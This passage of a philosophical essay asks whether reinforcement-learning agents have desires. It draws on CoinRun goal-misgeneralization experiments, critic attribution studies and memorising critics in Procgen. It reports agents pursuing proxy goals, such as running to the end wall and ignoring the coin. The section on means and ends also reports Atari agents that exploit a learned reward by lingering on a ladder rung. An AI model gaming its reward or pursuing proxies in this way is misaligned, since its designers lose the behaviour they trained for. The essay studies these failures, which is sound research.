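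Butlin's earlier paper *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017) suggests another way to describe the corridor agent. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the paper argues against Schroeder that desires are distinct from basic drives such as the drive for food. The program that gives a reward of 10 for touching a lamp resembles such a drive more than a desire, since it determines what counts as reward without the agent having to learn anything about lamps.

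Butlin sets demanding conditions on desire mainly because of Quinn's Radioman, who is in a state that makes him turn on radios. The state causes action but is cut off from everything else he cares about, and Butlin infers that causing action isn't enough for desire. The reward theorist can question whether this reasoning applies to the corridor agent. Radioman is strange partly because he has other concerns and the radios serve none of them, whereas the corridor agent has no other concerns from which its pursuit of lamps could be cut off. The reward theorist can also point out that Butlin lists a common reward signal among the processes that make desires coherent, and that the reward theory says desires consist in this signal. If the signal helps to turn a person's goals into desires, they can fairly ask why it doesn't help in the same way in a simpler creature.

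The teaching slides raise a similar doubt about whether Butlin's conditions are necessary for desire or merely typical of human desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, whose 2025 paper the slides compare with his, argue that language agents have desires on almost every leading theory of mind, and that anyone who disagrees must justify the extra conditions. They add one restriction themselves, that a thing has no mental states if another being's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does, as a puppeteer's explain a puppet's movements. The corridor agent satisfies this restriction, since its designers chose the reward but had no view about whether it should step left or right at a given bend.

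That is enough to show that the agent isn't a puppet, but the arguments that language agents have desires rely on features it lacks. Language agents store their goals as English sentences, so an interpreter can read a goal and check it against what the agent does. The corridor agent has no such sentences. On the richer theories it wants nothing, and on the thinner ones either its behaviour or its reward system determines what it wants, and the two may determine different desires.

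## When the critic values a correlate: the coin and the end wall

The corridor agent is imaginary, so we chose its critic's weights ourselves. Researchers have measured what a real critic learned from training with the same ambiguity. Their agent plays CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps from left to right past enemies, buzzsaws and lava pits. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A program builds each level from a number, so an agent can train on as many levels as its designers like. Each level has a single coin, the only source of reward, and ends when the character collects it or dies, or after 1,000 steps. The character starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right, so a player who wanted the coin would play the same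 way as one who only wanted to reach the end of the level.

### Moving the coin

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train an actor-critic agent on a later version of the game, in which the coin gives a reward of 10 and always lies beside the wall at the right-hand end. After 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, the agent reliably reached the coin. The researchers then tested it, without further training, on levels where the coin lay at a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Agents trained with other random seeds did the same.

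An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, because the coin lies somewhere along the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a similarly trained agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and pressing right and down collected it in 55.50%. The gap is unlikely to be luck over so many levels, but the trained agent is also better at staying alive, which may account for all of it. In one level the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in view behind the agent.

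Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a sharper control, in which they made the coin invisible. Their agent's average reward over 1,000 episodes was nearly the same as with a visible coin, so it evidently didn't steer by the sight of the coin. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent would miss an invisible one, so it may have been slightly drawn to coins, though it generally ran past them.

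When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the moved coin far more often at test, and more randomisation increased this further. Shah and colleagues scattered the coin over the last 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent collected coins anywhere in a level. So this kind of network learns to pursue coins quite readily when the coin isn't always at the end wall. But these agents were trained differently from the original one, so their behaviour doesn't show that the original agent wanted the coin all along.

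It is a little surprising that 2% is enough, and Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that it need not be. They compare a true goal, such as getting the coin, with a *proxy* goal, such as reaching the end. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal, and *non-distinguishing* otherwise. All the original CoinRun levels are non-distinguishing. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the distinguishing ones, so it loses at most α on average. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best possible average return, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at this policy.

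With α at 0.02, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 2% of the maximum return. The theorem concerns what training could produce, and Langosco and colleagues' agents did better than the worst case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a different training objective closes the gap. Under this objective, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's *regret* is greatest, meaning its return falls furthest short of the best possible. An agent that ignores the coin would then keep meeting levels with moved coins. In their experiments with small grid worlds, existing methods based on this idea were more robust than ordinary training, though they sometimes still produced an agent that pursued the proxy. Such methods provide the kind of training the stricter tracking theorist wanted for the corridor agent, in which the candidate contents vary independently.

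### What the critic valued

The experiments so far concern the actor. To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and averaged the critic's output for each group. The average output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. Whether a coin was visible made no significant difference at any stage.

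We would expect this rise towards the end from an accurate critic. The agent's γ is 0.999, so a certain reward of 10 is worth about 6.1 at a distance of 500 steps and 9.5 at a distance of 50. Cobbe and colleagues say that the best play takes between 50 and 500 steps, depending on the level. Near the end there are also fewer obstacles left that could kill the character. In training, seeing either the end wall or the coin was evidence that the reward was close and that few obstacles remained. This critic seems to have learned to use the wall, or something else about the end of the level, and not the coin. It corresponds to the corridor critic with a weight of 1 on the door and 0 on the lamp.

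The comparison between stages doesn't show that the wall itself raised the value, because much else changes during a level. In a further test, the researchers altered the game to let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's output was highest when the agent was touching the wall but had not yet gone through it. In the typical episode they present, the output peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training.

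In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. If it had even a 3% chance of stopping each time, the probability of 114 episodes without a stop would be only about 3%. An actor that followed the critic's values would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic learned to value the wall and the actor learned to move right, and that neither learned to pursue the coin.

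The actor and critic share a trunk, so both had access to the same information, but they used it differently. The paper attributes their disagreement to different *inductive biases*, meaning tendencies to settle on some solutions sooner than others. Garcin and colleagues' assembly line example, where the critic has to count the remaining parts and the actor doesn't, suggests why the biases might differ. Similarly, in the training levels the actor could nearly always go right and only had to time its jumps, whereas the critic had to predict how much of the level remained.

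In the test with the permeable wall, the critic received images unlike any from training, because no training level contained anything beyond the wall. Its lower output there might mean that it values walls, or it might be what this network produces for an unfamiliar image. The actor hadn't seen such images either, so it may have continued right because that was its usual response and nothing in the image prompted a different one.

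### What attribution maps can and cannot show

An *attribution map* marks the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. Langosco and colleagues made theirs by computing the gradient of the critic's output with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. They looked only at the size of each gradient and ignored its sign, which often made little sense (a buzzsaw might appear to raise the value). The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, and occasionally highlighted enemies and buzzsaws. The researchers say the maps alone suggest that the wall mattered more than the coin, but the coin might still have mattered somewhat.

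Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had already analysed a CoinRun agent in more detail, and their results can look like evidence that the critic values coins. They trained a network on the original game for about two billion steps and traced its value output back to the third of the five layers that process the image. Their method, *integrated gradients*, raises the layer's activity from zero to its actual level in small steps and adds up each unit's effect on the value along the way. These effects sum to the difference between the value the network gives the observation and the value it gives when the layer has no activity. Hilton and colleagues grouped the units into a few features, most of them easy to recognise, including one for coins, one for buzzsaws and one for enemies moving left. A separate analysis of the same layer found a feature for long walls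 that face left. Coins usually raised the value and enemies usually lowered it.

They also checked some features by editing the network. After they removed the buzzsaw feature, the agent died on buzzsaws in 12.76% of levels instead of 0.37%, while its deaths from enemies barely changed. This is much better evidence than a map, because it shows that the feature affected what the agent did. But when they made the buzzsaws themselves invisible, the original agent failed on them in 32.20% of levels, so the edited agent must have had other ways of detecting them. Both of their edits concerned hazards, so neither tested whether the agent steered by coins.

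Their most suggestive evidence about coins is an error the network made. In this version the value estimates the discounted chance of finishing the level, and it jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The shape was next to a wall, as every coin had been in training, so the network may have been responding to a coin beside a wall. We can't infer that a coin on its own would have raised the value.

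Later tests support this. When researchers ran this published network on levels with moved coins, it too ran past them. The same attribution tools generally showed no positive effect from the coin on such levels, and the features that responded to coins also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. The attribution result is only moderately strong, because the levels came from a slightly different version of the game and the tools keep only the most influential features, so they could have missed a weak coin feature.

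The coin feature also responded strongly to a speed indicator. The original game paints two small squares in the top left corner of the screen to show the character's speed, and the feature responded when the first was white, which means the character is moving right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so later layers can tell the two cases apart by position. The feature therefore represents something like "a coin on the right, or a full-speed signal in the corner". A defender of the feature view would have to say whether such an agent has a single desire with this either-or content or two separate desires.

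Even a perfect attribution leaves some things open. Suppose a critic adds up the strengths of a coin feature and a wall feature, each worth 1 when the object is in view, but never lets the total go above 1. Either object alone then produces the full effect, and the pair produces no more. With both on the screen, three reasonable ways of measuring their importance give these results:

| Measure | Coin | Wall |
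|---|---|---|
| Gradient at this image | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ |
| Fall in value if we remove only this object | 0 | 0 |

None of the three shows that a lone coin would raise the value by 1. To find that out, we have to show the critic a coin without a wall. Langosco and colleagues' comparison included coins at earlier stages of a level, and these coins made no significant difference, which is evidence against a critic of this kind. A comparison restricted to the end of the level could not have ruled out such a critic.

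Hilton and colleagues use another example to explain why attributions sometimes have the wrong sign. If the value ought to rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view, the critic could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both critics fit the training levels. On the feature view, an agent with the second critic would want coins and be averse to walls, although it runs to a wall in every level. A more natural description is that the negative weight corrects an overestimate from the coin feature and reflects no attitude to walls. If so, we can't infer desires from each feature's contribution separately, even when we have measured the contributions correctly.

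Attribution to the value output also gives no information about the actor. The map of the end wall showed fairly well what the critic responded to, but no one could have predicted from it that the agent would go through the wall 114 times out of 114.

### Four answers about one agent

The theories from the earlier sections now give different answers about an agent that exists:

| Position | What the CoinRun agent wants | Grounds |
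|---|---|---|
| Feature view | To be at the end wall | The critic's output peaks there, and a coin adds nothing measurable |
| Schroeder and Arpaly, if the game's collision check is part of the agent | To touch the coin | The check triggers the reward, and only the coin sets it off |
| Shea's test, with collecting coins as the task | To reach the coin, so far as representing a coin amounts to wanting it | Correlation with the coin explains the agent's success directly |
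| Action theory and the behavioural objective, meaning the goal inferred from conduct | To go right | The agent passes coins and walls alike |
| Strict tracking theory | Nothing determinate | Training never separated the coin, the wall and the right-hand end |
| Butlin's conditions on desire | Nothing | The agent has no state that serves as an objective in its reasoning |

The asymmetric agent in the previous section had a critic that tracked lamps and an actor that steered by doors, which showed that an agent's critic and behaviour could point to different desires. The same happens here in an ordinary agent, whose actor and critic share one network, one reward and the same images. The critic and the behaviour point to different desires, and neither is a desire for the coin.

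After training, the critic's output plays no part in choosing the agent's actions. A critic-based theorist could still describe the agent as weak-willed, like someone who thinks it best to stay at home and goes out anyway. But the comparison is strained, because a weak-willed person's judgement usually has some influence on what she does, and she may regret ignoring it.

If training resumed, the critic's preference for the wall would affect the agent's behavior for a while. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 9.9 at the permeable wall and 8 just beyond it. Going through produces an error of 0.999 × 8 − 9.9, or about −1.9, so the actor would learn to go through less often. But each visit to a wall without a coin would also lower the critic's estimate, and eventually the critic would assign no value to the wall or the space behind it. A reward theorist can fairly say that the actor and critic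 disagree so starkly only because the test froze them both.

If the agent wants to go right, as its behaviour suggests, it is hard to see what would satisfy it. Armstrong and colleagues' agent kept jumping against the solid end wall. In training, only the coin ended the pursuit, since collecting it ended the level. Some human desires, such as the desire to be ever richer, also have no natural stopping point, so this objection isn't decisive. But on Whyte's account, a desire is for whatever ends it and reinforces the action that led there, which implies that the agent wants the coin rather than to go right. Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by claiming less. On their definition, an agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if we can view it as performing that task well. Several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour, and the agent need not represent or desire any of them.

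### Is the wall only a sign of the coin?

Someone who thinks the CoinRun agent wants the coin can accept the results of the critic experiments and interpret the wall as a cue for the coin. People's reward systems also respond to cues for what they want, sometimes more strongly than to the thing itself. We don't conclude from a diner's response to a menu that the diner wants the menu rather than the food. On this view, the agent wants the coin, and its critic responds to the wall as the monkey's dopamine cells responded to the light.

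On Pober's rule, though, a response to a cue amounts to a desire for something else only if the agent associates the cue with that thing, and the critic data count against such an association. If the critic treated the wall as a sign of the coin, it should value a wall with no coin beside it less than a wall with one. But its average output at the end of a level was about the same with and without a coin in view.

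The defender can answer that the critic never had the chance to learn better, because every end wall in training had a coin. This is true, but it only explains why the association is missing. She can also point out that a difference can be real without being statistically significant. An average over 950 images can hide a small effect, the coin did light up on some attribution maps, and Langosco and colleagues' agent collected slightly more coins than a blind one would have. So there may be a weak response to coins. But if the agent desired the coin and the wall were merely its sign, we would expect the coin to matter at least when the wall was already in view. The measurements suggest that it mattered little or not at all.

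A better argument that the agent wants the coin appeals to the reward it receives on getting one. Suppose the agent is still learning and bumps into a moved coin in the middle of a level, where the critic's output is 8. The level ends and the error is 10 + 0 − 8 = 2, a strong positive signal. When the agent reaches a wall with no coin, it gets no reward. The coin therefore still reinforces whatever the agent did to get it, and more strongly than in training, because the critic no longer predicts it. But an *invisible* coin would produce the same signal, as a lamp would on a blank screen, so the argument supports this conclusion only if the game's collision check counts as part of the agent.

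Some agents have come to treat a step toward reward as the goal, and they behave differently from the CoinRun agent. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes Atari agents from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues. These agents trained on a learned reward function, which tended to give reward where real reward was only expected. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent must climb a ladder to fetch a key. Finishing the level ends the game, but an agent can return to the top rung repeatedly, and the trained agent stayed there indefinitely.

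An ordinary critic doesn't reward the agent in this way. Like the green door, a wall that stays in view produces a slightly negative error at every step, so the agent gains nothing by lingering. The defender of the cue is right that the critic's response to the wall is a forecast and not a reward. But it is a forecast of reward in general, and nothing in the measurements ties it to coins.

A means can also come to look like an end without a learned reward function. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so picking up every key led to more reward. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying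 to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen. The natural explanation is that the agent has a habit that used to earn reward, although most people would say it wants keys. Running to the right can fairly be described as the same kind of habit.

### Which correlate wins

Researchers have begun to study what else in the learning process determines whether an agent pursues the coin or the end of the level when training doesn't settle it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes, and then gave them a choice between two objects. Some agents trained on one target, and others on two in sequence. The main analysis covers 108 agents, each tested 100 times on each of the 276 pairs of 24 objects. The objects included a colour and shapes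 that no agent had trained on.

Nothing in the training rewarded consistent choices between such objects, but the agents chose fairly consistently. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. An agent is predicted to choose an object about 73% of the time if it scores 1 point more than the alternative, and about 88% of the time if it scores 2 points more. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Even if such agents want nothing determinate, their behavior is orderly enough to be predicted in situations they have never encountered.

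Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses attracted agents most. But colour mattered more when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Which feature matters more appears to depend on the particular shapes, colours and network.

What the agent learns to value also depends on the order of training. In Brown and Young's agents, a preference learned in the first stage persisted through the second, even when the second target shared no features with the first. If the two targets shared a feature, such as redness, the preference for that feature grew stronger, and the agent learned to value the new shape much less than it otherwise would have. Swapping the stages could leave the agent with quite different preferences.

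The learning rule from the corridor suggests how this could happen. If green doors already have a weight of 1 when lamps first appear beside them, the critic predicts the reward without error, so the lamp's weight never grows. Something similar may have happened in CoinRun if the network learned to detect the end wall sooner than the coin. The wall would then have accounted for the rise in value before the coin feature could contribute much. Langosco and colleagues likewise expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, but their experiments don't show when the critic began to use the wall.

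Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity after training, using a proprietary method. Two of the five authors, including Armstrong, worked at the company Aligned AI. The method used the original levels, plus unrewarded images from 50 levels with moved coins, to build two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person then looked at a typical high-scoring image for each and picked the coin. After further training on that candidate, the agent collected the moved coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, without a person's choice, collected it in 65.42%. The person's choice supplied one bit of information that the rewards in the original levels could not have provided.

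## When the critic memorises levels: backgrounds and remaining steps

The CoinRun critic responded to something that stood beside the reward in every training level. A critic can also learn to respond to things that predict reward only because the agent has played the same levels many times. A blue background generally has no bearing on the distance to the goal, but if the blue level in the training set happens to be long, blue reliably predicts a long wait. If the critic's features determine what the agent wants, an agent trained on that set might want black backgrounds, which sounds absurd. Whether this conclusion follows depends on how a theory connects the critic's output with desire.

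### Two openings that call for the same action

Raileanu and Fergus give an example from Ninja, where the only reward is 10 at the goal. The opening screens of two levels show the agent, the bombs and the platform in the same arrangement, and the best action in both is to move right. Only the decoration differs, with a black background in one level and a blue one in the other. Further on, the levels look quite different. A PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50.

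The reward therefore arrives sooner in the black level, and the critic should value its opening more. Raileanu and Fergus set γ to 0.999 for the Procgen games, which makes the openings worth about 9.8 and 9.5. At 0.99, which they used only for a separate set of simulated control tasks, the openings would be worth about 7.9 and 6.1. Training also rescaled the rewards, so only the proportions carry over. The screen shows only part of the level, so only the decoration in the opening indicates how long the level is. The critic has to use the decoration to get both values right, whereas the actor can ignore it.

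The choice of γ affects how much memorising levels reduces the critic's error. If the critic gave both openings the same value, the best value would be their average, which would be wrong by about 0.9 each time at γ = 0.99 and by about 0.13 at 0.999. Training penalises the square of the error, so the penalty is about fifty times smaller at 0.999, the setting Raileanu and Fergus used. At that setting, a level's length alone is a weak reason to memorise it, and its difficulty is probably a stronger one. Their PPO agent averaged 7.3 on the Ninja levels it had trained on, so it failed in roughly a quarter of its episodes. A level it always finishes and a level it usually fails differ in value by several points, whatever γ is.

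### What training on 200 levels does to the critic

Raileanu and Fergus trained their agents on 200 levels of each game and tested them on levels from the game's full range. They plotted the critic's output over one Ninja level. For a PPO agent trained on 200 levels, the output rose in nearly a straight line from the first step to the last. This is close to the correct value, since the discounted value of a reward of 10 grows almost linearly over 50 steps at a discount factor of 0.999. But the output could only follow that line if it depended on the number of steps remaining, which the screen doesn't show. The output of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not follow such a line. They found the same contrast in single levels of CoinRun, Climber and Jumper.

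They also compared the critic's values for the opening screens of 200 levels that every agent had trained on. The values varied most for agents trained on the fewest levels. This is the most direct sign of memorisation, because a critic that relied only on what an opening shows about the task would give most openings similar values.

Raileanu and Fergus trained six PPO agents on different numbers of levels, from 200 to 10,000. In most games, the agents with less accurate critics did better on new levels. Raileanu and Fergus take this as evidence that an accurate critic harms the features it shares with the actor. However, the number of training levels alone could explain both the less accurate critics and the better performance, since more levels are harder to memorise and also teach the actor more.

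In the last test, the researchers gave each of 1,000 screens from 20 training levels ten other backgrounds. The values from ordinary PPO changed more than the advantages their own agents predicted. So the background did affect the critic's output. But the test measured only the size of the change, so it can't confirm that black raised the value. Advantages are also usually smaller than values, which may account for some of the gap. There was no significant difference in how much the agents' action probabilities changed.

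### Keeping memorised information out of the actor

The remedy has two parts. The first, called DAAC, uses separate networks for the actor and critic and trains the actor's network to predict the advantage. The second adds an adversary, a small network that receives the actor's features for two screens from the same episode and predicts which screen came first. The actor's network is trained to keep this prediction at fifty-fifty, which discourages features that carry the number of remaining steps. The critic is not trained against the adversary, and its values still rise in a nearly straight line.

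With PPO's score set at 100, DAAC averaged 162.3 on new levels across the 16 games, and the version with the adversary averaged 163.7. The best rival method scored 152.2 on new levels but did better on familiar ones, with 144.5 against 132.2. The adversary's 1.4 points are small next to a run-to-run variation of about 6, so nearly all the gain came from DAAC itself. Two variants did worse on new levels. One had separate networks, but its actor's network predicted the value instead of the advantage, and the other had a single network that predicted both. An accurate critic therefore seems harmless as long as its training doesn't shape the actor's features.

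How much the method helps depends on the game. In BigFish the score on new levels rose from 3.7 to 18.5, but in CaveFlyer it stayed at about 5. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) recommends comparing such scores with those of a policy that presses buttons at random. On new levels of Heist, random play scored 3.15, PPO 2.5 and the full method 3.5, so the improvement there hardly counts as learning to play. Scores also depend on how an agent picks its actions. Keshari's Miner agents scored 5.93 when they sampled actions from their learned probabilities and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. DAAC's released code samples by default. Anyone who infers an agent's desires from its behaviour therefore has to decide which of these two ways of acting to treat as the agent's own.

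### Later evidence on memorising critics

*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it can be good for a critic to memorise levels. The researchers gave the critic, but not the actor, an arbitrary number identifying the level the agent was playing. In one design, the critic had a separate output for each level on top of shared features. In the other, the number rescaled and shifted the critic's features. Over the 16 Procgen games, average return on unseen levels rose by 40.8% with the first design and by 21.2% with the second. In a separate walking task, when the researchers also gave the number to the actor, return collapsed on both old and new terrain.

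The Ninja openings illustrate why the critic benefits from telling levels apart. At γ = 0.99, a critic that can't do so values both openings at about 6.95. If the agent takes a five-step detour in the black level, it still earns about 7.5, so the detour receives a credit of about 0.5. In the blue level, even the best possible play returns 6.05 and receives a credit of −0.9. These misplaced credits cancel when averaged over the actions in each level, by the same baseline argument that applied to the corridor agent. But an agent learns from individual samples, and Liu and colleagues show that its learning path can be much worse even though the average update is the same. Their gains start from a low base, however. Their ordinary agent scored 3.39 on unseen Ninja levels, against 5.9 for Raileanu and Fergus's PPO after the same number of steps on the same number of levels, though the set-ups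 may differ in other ways.

Garcin and colleagues measured how much information about the identity of the level a PPO agent's features carry. When the actor and critic had separate networks, the critic's features carried 35% more than those of a shared network, and the actor's carried 20% less. They also prove a limit on the *generalisation gap*, which is the return on training levels minus the return across all possible levels:

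gap ≤ √(2D² · I / n)

Here n is the number of training levels, D is the range within which returns can fall, and I is the information that the actor's features carry about the level. The critic's features don't appear in the formula, so the critic can memorise levels without raising this limit. Garcin and colleagues disagree with Raileanu and Fergus about the remedy, though. They found that separating the networks was enough to improve PPO on both training levels and new ones, and that predicting the advantage made no noticeable difference.

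Memorising critics do cause trouble elsewhere. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), a paper on critics for language models, reports that on mathematics problems a critic that generates text was only modestly more accurate than a standard one when the problems were familiar, but had less than half its squared error on harder competition problems. *WCM* (2026) trains models that control robots from images and instructions. Replacing the critic's output with zero for every observation gave better results in unfamiliar conditions and similar results in familiar ones, though the paper says only that the overfitting may be linked to the critic. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses DAAC, with its separate networks, because a policy that shares features with a value estimate tends to overfit to its training tasks.

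The actor can also come to depend on the background independently of the critic. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, built a platform game in which they could change the appearance without changing the rules or rewards. Changing the background often made the success rate collapse. Under some visual changes the agent still moved forward but no longer completed the task.

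This idea goes back to Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019). *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* studies agents that overfit to parts of the observation that have no bearing on how the environment works. In its simplest model, the agent sees each situation twice, once in a form shared by all levels and once in a form that differs between levels. An agent with only one training level can rely on the two copies in any proportion and act identically, just as three critics could divide the value between the door and the lamp in any proportion. For a one-step version, the paper proves that ordinary training doesn't remove the agent's reliance on the level-specific copy.

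How much an agent memorises also depends on its network. In one test, Song and colleagues showed agents only the level-specific copy, so that memorising was the only way to do well. A simple image network could memorise 30 levels but not 50. A more modern network could memorise 2 but not 5, and a larger version of it could not memorise even 2. Raileanu and Fergus used the more modern type of network, and its value estimates still distinguished 200 levels. But the tasks were very different, because Song and colleagues' agents had to work out every action from the memorised copy, while the Ninja critic only had to assign a number to a screen.

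### What a constant background adds to the learning signal

Suppose, then, that a critic values black backgrounds. Let U(s) be the part of its estimate that ignores the background, and let b be a fixed bonus that it adds throughout a black level, so that V(s) = U(s) + b. The TD error at an ordinary step is

δ = r + γ[U(s′) + b] − [U(s) + b] = [r + γU(s′) − U(s)] − (1 − γ)b

The last pair of square brackets contains the error the critic would produce without the bonus, so the background adds −(1 − γ)b. At the last step of the level there is no next situation to value, so the background adds −b. With b = 2, these amounts are −0.02 and −2 at γ = 0.99, and −0.002 and −2 at γ = 0.999.

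The black background thus raises the critic's output by 2 throughout the level but never makes a positive contribution to the learning signal. The green door made a positive contribution of 0.99 times its weight when it came into view. The black background is already there on the first screen. A TD error compares two successive situations in the same episode, and nothing precedes the first screen, so no TD error includes the background's arrival.

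A real critic's bonus for black would probably shrink during the level. Near the goal, the long level and the short one have the same number of steps left, so an accurate critic would reduce the bonus to zero by then. A shrinking bonus still subtracts, but more at each ordinary step and less at the end. Whether the bonus shrinks or stays constant, the rest of the estimate has to offset what it subtracts. If the critic is accurate and the level holds no surprises, every error in the level is 0.

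The feature view rests on the claim that a desire takes its content from whatever contributes to the learning signal. On that claim, the agent need not want black backgrounds, because its response to them contributes nothing positive. Arpaly and Schroeder can reach the same conclusion more directly, since the agent is never rewarded for blackness. Pober locates desire in expected reward, but he identifies an active desire with a *rise* in expected reward, and black produces no rise within a level. The feature view does need to be narrowed, though, to the claim that the agent wants only features that make the learning signal more positive, rather than everything its critic responds to.

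Even that restriction needs care. Suppose the critic gives blue a bonus of −2. The blue background then adds 0.02 to the signal at every ordinary step and 2 at the last, so a theory that looked only for positive contributions would conclude that the agent wants blue. But the signal is positive because something bad is about to end, which is closer to relief than to desire. By the same reasoning, the −2 at the end of a black level looks like disappointment at losing the black background, which would suggest that the agent wanted it. However, every valued feature loses its bonus at the last step, because a finished episode is worth 0 by convention. In a level the agent completes, the reward of 10 also arrives at that step. The end of the episode is therefore a poor place to look for the agent's attitude to any one feature.

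### Why high value is not enough

A theory that infers desires from high expected value, such as the proposal that preferences are a critic's values, has more difficulty with these cases. At γ = 0.99 the critic values the black opening 1.8 points above the blue one. The problem is clearer with Liu and colleagues' critics. If such a critic values level 17 above the rest, the theory seems to imply that the agent wants to be in level 17. Yet the network that acts never receives the level's number, and the engineers discard both the number and the critic when training ends.

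One possible explanation is that the agent can't affect the background, since, as Garcin and colleagues note, a policy has no control over which level it plays. But people often want things they can't affect, as Ben does when he wants the Blue Jackets to win. Ben's case differs because the result of the game reaches him as news, which can raise his expectations, whereas the colour of the background is never news to the agent within a level.

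A better explanation is that preferences are comparisons between available options. Nothing the agent does in a black level changes the background, so the bonus applies equally to all its options and doesn't affect the comparison. But then whether the agent lacks a desire for black backgrounds depends on which options it has. If a planning agent could choose between the two openings by comparing the critic's values, it would choose the black one. That would be a good choice among its training levels, where black does mean earlier reward, but a superstition in unfamiliar ones. The defender can then say that the agent wants early reward and that black is only a cue for it. This seems right as a description of the training levels, but it depends on a link between the cue and what it predicts, which a critic with a single output doesn't contain.

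### Backgrounds that move and floors that change colour

Some backgrounds change during a level. Song and colleagues' main example is the game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, in which their agents trained on 47 levels and earned reward for moving the character to the right. Maps of what influenced the agent highlighted the timer in the top left corner, as well as clouds and textures that slide backwards as the character runs forwards. An agent that saw only the scoreboard reached the same training score as one that saw the whole screen. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average score on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. These experiments show which features the agents relied on, but provide little evidence about how a critic would value them. In Sonic, less reward remains as the character advances, so a critic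 would probably attach a falling value to the clouds.

In a game like Ninja, where the only reward is at the goal, value rises with progress and a moving background can rise with it. Raileanu and Fergus point out that the pattern of the background can vary slightly from one screen to the next within a level, so a critic could use it to work out how far along the agent is. Suppose a level lasts 50 steps and the critic adds a bonus that grows by 0.04 a step, from 0 to 2. With a timer, the bonus grows whatever the agent does. With clouds, it grows only when the agent moves right. Halfway through, when the growing bonuses have reached 1, the contributions at γ = 0.99 are as follows:

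| Feature with the bonus | Agent moves right | Agent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| Black background, constant at 2 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Timer | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Clouds | +0.03 | −0.01 |

A feature adds to the learning signal only if its bonus grows by a factor of more than 1/γ per step, which means growth of more than about 1% here and 0.1% at γ = 0.999. A bonus that grows more slowly raises the critic's output but lowers the signal. The nearly straight line in Raileanu and Fergus's plot is therefore compatible with errors close to zero, because an accurate value rises through the level at exactly the rate that discounting requires.

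The timer and the clouds pass the test that the black background failed. A trigger-based theorist therefore has to allow that the agent may want the clouds to slide backwards, and perhaps that it wants time to pass. The timer's contribution is the same whatever the agent does, so on average it has no effect on what the actor learns. But Schroeder's theory doesn't require control, and people want time to pass, for instance on a long flight. The case for the clouds is stronger, because the agent makes them move and the signal reinforces the steps that do so. A desire for the clouds to slide would be hard to distinguish from a habit of running to the right, like that of the CoinRun agent, unless someone made the clouds slide while the character stood still.

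A critic's tendency to value one colour more highly could also matter if the agent could change the colour. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, modifies some maze games so that an otherwise useless action, "drop", repaints the floor in view with random colours, to test whether the novelty distracts the agent. Imagine a simpler version in which the whole floor takes a single colour, and a critic that adds 2 to its value estimate when the floor is black. If pressing the button turns a red floor black, the change adds 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 to the error. If it turns a black floor red, the change adds −2. An agent that was still learning would start pressing the button on red floors and leaving black ones alone, until enough black floors had failed to bring better results and the critic's bonus for black had worn away. While that lasted, the agent's behaviour and its learning signal would both support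 saying that it wanted a black floor.

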